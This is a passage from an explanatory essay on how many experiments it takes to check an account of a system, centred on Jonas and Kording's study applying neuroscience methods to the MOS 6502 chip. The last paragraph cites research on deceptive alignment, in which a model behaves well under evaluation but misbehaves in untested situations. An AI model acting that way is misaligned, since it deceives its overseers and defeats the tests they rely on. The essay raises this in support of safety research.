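| 10% of experiments | 30 | 70 |
| 1% | 300 | 691 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 6,908 |
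| one in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes few additional experiments, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires ten times as many experiments. Almost no feasible test would detect the error in an account that is wrong about only one of the 2ⁿ silencing patterns, for instance because it leaves out the hidden set among 40 parts. To have a 95% chance of finding that error, the experimenter would have to try 95% of the patterns without repeating any, which would take about 33,000 years at one per second.

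The guarantee also covers only the kind of experiment that the experimenter samples. For the system with 20 interchangeable parts, the account that the behaviour always continues will almost certainly pass 300 tests if each test silences each part with a probability of 50%. But if a disease silences each part with a probability of 90%, all 20 are silent in about one case in eight, and the account is wrong in those cases. Circuits that match a neural network on test data can fail on other inputs for the same reason.

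Even someone who knows all of a system's rules may not be able to confirm that a short description holds for every input. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no program can always decide whether a system of their unrestricted kind stays within a factor k of a given function on every input. They imagine a system that first runs another program on its input, then gives an answer just outside the permitted range if that program accepts the input and the right answer if it doesn't. A method that could always confirm the approximation could also confirm that the other program never accepts anything, which no general method can do.

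### Finding an account to check

The figure of 300 applies to an account chosen before the tests. If experimenters collect results first and then look for an account that fits, a wrong one may fit by luck. With N candidates, the chance that at least one sufficiently bad candidate passes all m experiments is at most N × e^(−εm), so the number of experiments needed rises to ln(N/δ)/ε.

Short descriptions need fewer experiments to test, which is a reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on human taste. There are 2ᵇ possible descriptions of b bits. At the same ε and δ, the formula gives around 70,000 experiments for 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, and 55 million for a description made of 100,000 eight-bit numbers. That many experiments are enough to expose bad descriptions, but the totals don't include the work of searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and a good description may not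 exist.

A good guess can replace much of the search. Krakauer and colleagues describe how Jeffress proposed in 1948 that animals could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. In his scheme, signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays, and a neuron fires when both reach it together, so the position of the active neuron indicates the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls, but gerbils turned out to solve the problem differently. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that even extensive recordings would have led to such a full explanation if nobody had first analysed the task.

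### Neuroscientists and a microprocessor

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes hypothetical researchers who measure a computer's voltages and heat and learn which parts are busy, but not how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope images, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record or change any of them.

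Engineers already understand this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder or a *register*, which stores a small amount of data. Then it fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. For each game, they forced the transistors on, one at a time, and recorded whether the system still drew the first frame. This is the opposite of silencing, although they call it a lesion. Changing 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.)

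No transistor in the chip is specific to one game, even if removing it stops only Donkey Kong. The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and removing them might have different effects on another game. Testing one transistor at a time also can't reveal whether another acts as its backup, and testing every pair would take about 6.2 million experiments.

Other standard methods produced results that resembled brain data:

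| Method | Result | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | several apparent types | the chip has only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few respond strongly to brightness | the five examples shown don't control brightness directly |
| Average the activity in each region | rhythms that differ between regions | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
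| Test whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another | some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | in Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six underlying signals | matches for the clock and the read-write signal | both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

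Jonas and Kording had more than enough data. They also started with an essentially perfect predictive model, since their simulator could predict the result of any experiment on the chip. But they lacked a way to group 3,510 transistors into a few working units. The games didn't help, because starting one involves many functions at once. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have shown more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could also have searched for one. They write that a correct guess about the structure would be "reasonably easy to test", but the number of possible models of a brain is enormous.

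The chip also shows how the rival definitions differ. Its simulator predicts everything but isn't a short account. The engineers' description is short and explains how the chip can run any program. But it would presumably fail Ramaswamy's test, because someone who has learned it from a textbook can't quickly name the smallest set of transistors that would start Donkey Kong.

### Was the chip a fair test?

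In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains contain backup circuits, respond differently from one occasion to the next, and rewire themselves as they learn. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* (2017), he suggested the reverse experiment of using a logic analyser, a tool engineers use to study chips, on a brain. It would fail completely, so a method's failure on the wrong kind of system proves little.

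Jonas and Kording accept that the chip differs from a brain, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of part, no randomness and only a few thousand transistors. This is a fair answer, but some methods may still work only on brains. Their users would then have to explain which feature of brains makes them work.

Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody was playing the games. The data covered ten seconds of a game running by itself, and the analysis tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer trying to copy the machine would start with the positions of objects on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, then ask how the chip produced them. Jonas and Kording had explained that their simulator was too slow to play games on and lacked the input hardware.

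NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests an approach that the study didn't try. Researchers could set the voltages on a single transistor to learn what it does, then do the same for small groups that form logic gates, and then for adders and larger units. This is close to value injection, which provably works for some large classes of circuits. According to the post, though, nobody knows what the brain's larger units are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

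Lindsay would test the methods on trained artificial networks instead, because researchers who already know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, so an account of it can succeed only by predicting new experiments. But with a known design, researchers can detect an account that sounds convincing and is false. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends using fully known systems to test methods for research on tinnitus, a ringing in the ears.

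### When average accuracy is enough

Some uses can tolerate occasional mistakes. Lillicrap and Kording expect that a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements could help predict those movements for practical purposes, even if it leaves out much of what the neurons do. A few hundred tests on typical eye movements would be a reasonable check of such a model.

A surgeon who plans to stimulate one site in a patient's brain needs an accurate prediction for that site, and an account could be right about 99% of random interventions but wrong about that one. A single experiment on a closely similar intervention, if one is possible, may be more useful to the surgeon than hundreds of random ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine will keep working after losing any combination of ten particular parts can test all 1,024 combinations.

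Rare cases are hardest to check when nobody knows which inputs produce them. Barez and colleagues warn that common safety measures, which rely on training and testing a model's behaviour, are not robust to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing other goals. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that its testers never sample. Studying its internal mechanisms could help, but an account checked only on ordinary inputs can miss the same situations, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. To rule out such behaviour, researchers need a proof that covers all relevant inputs, like the ones Hadad and colleagues obtained for small regions around test images, or a known structure, such as monotonicity, that lets them infer the results of many experiments from one.
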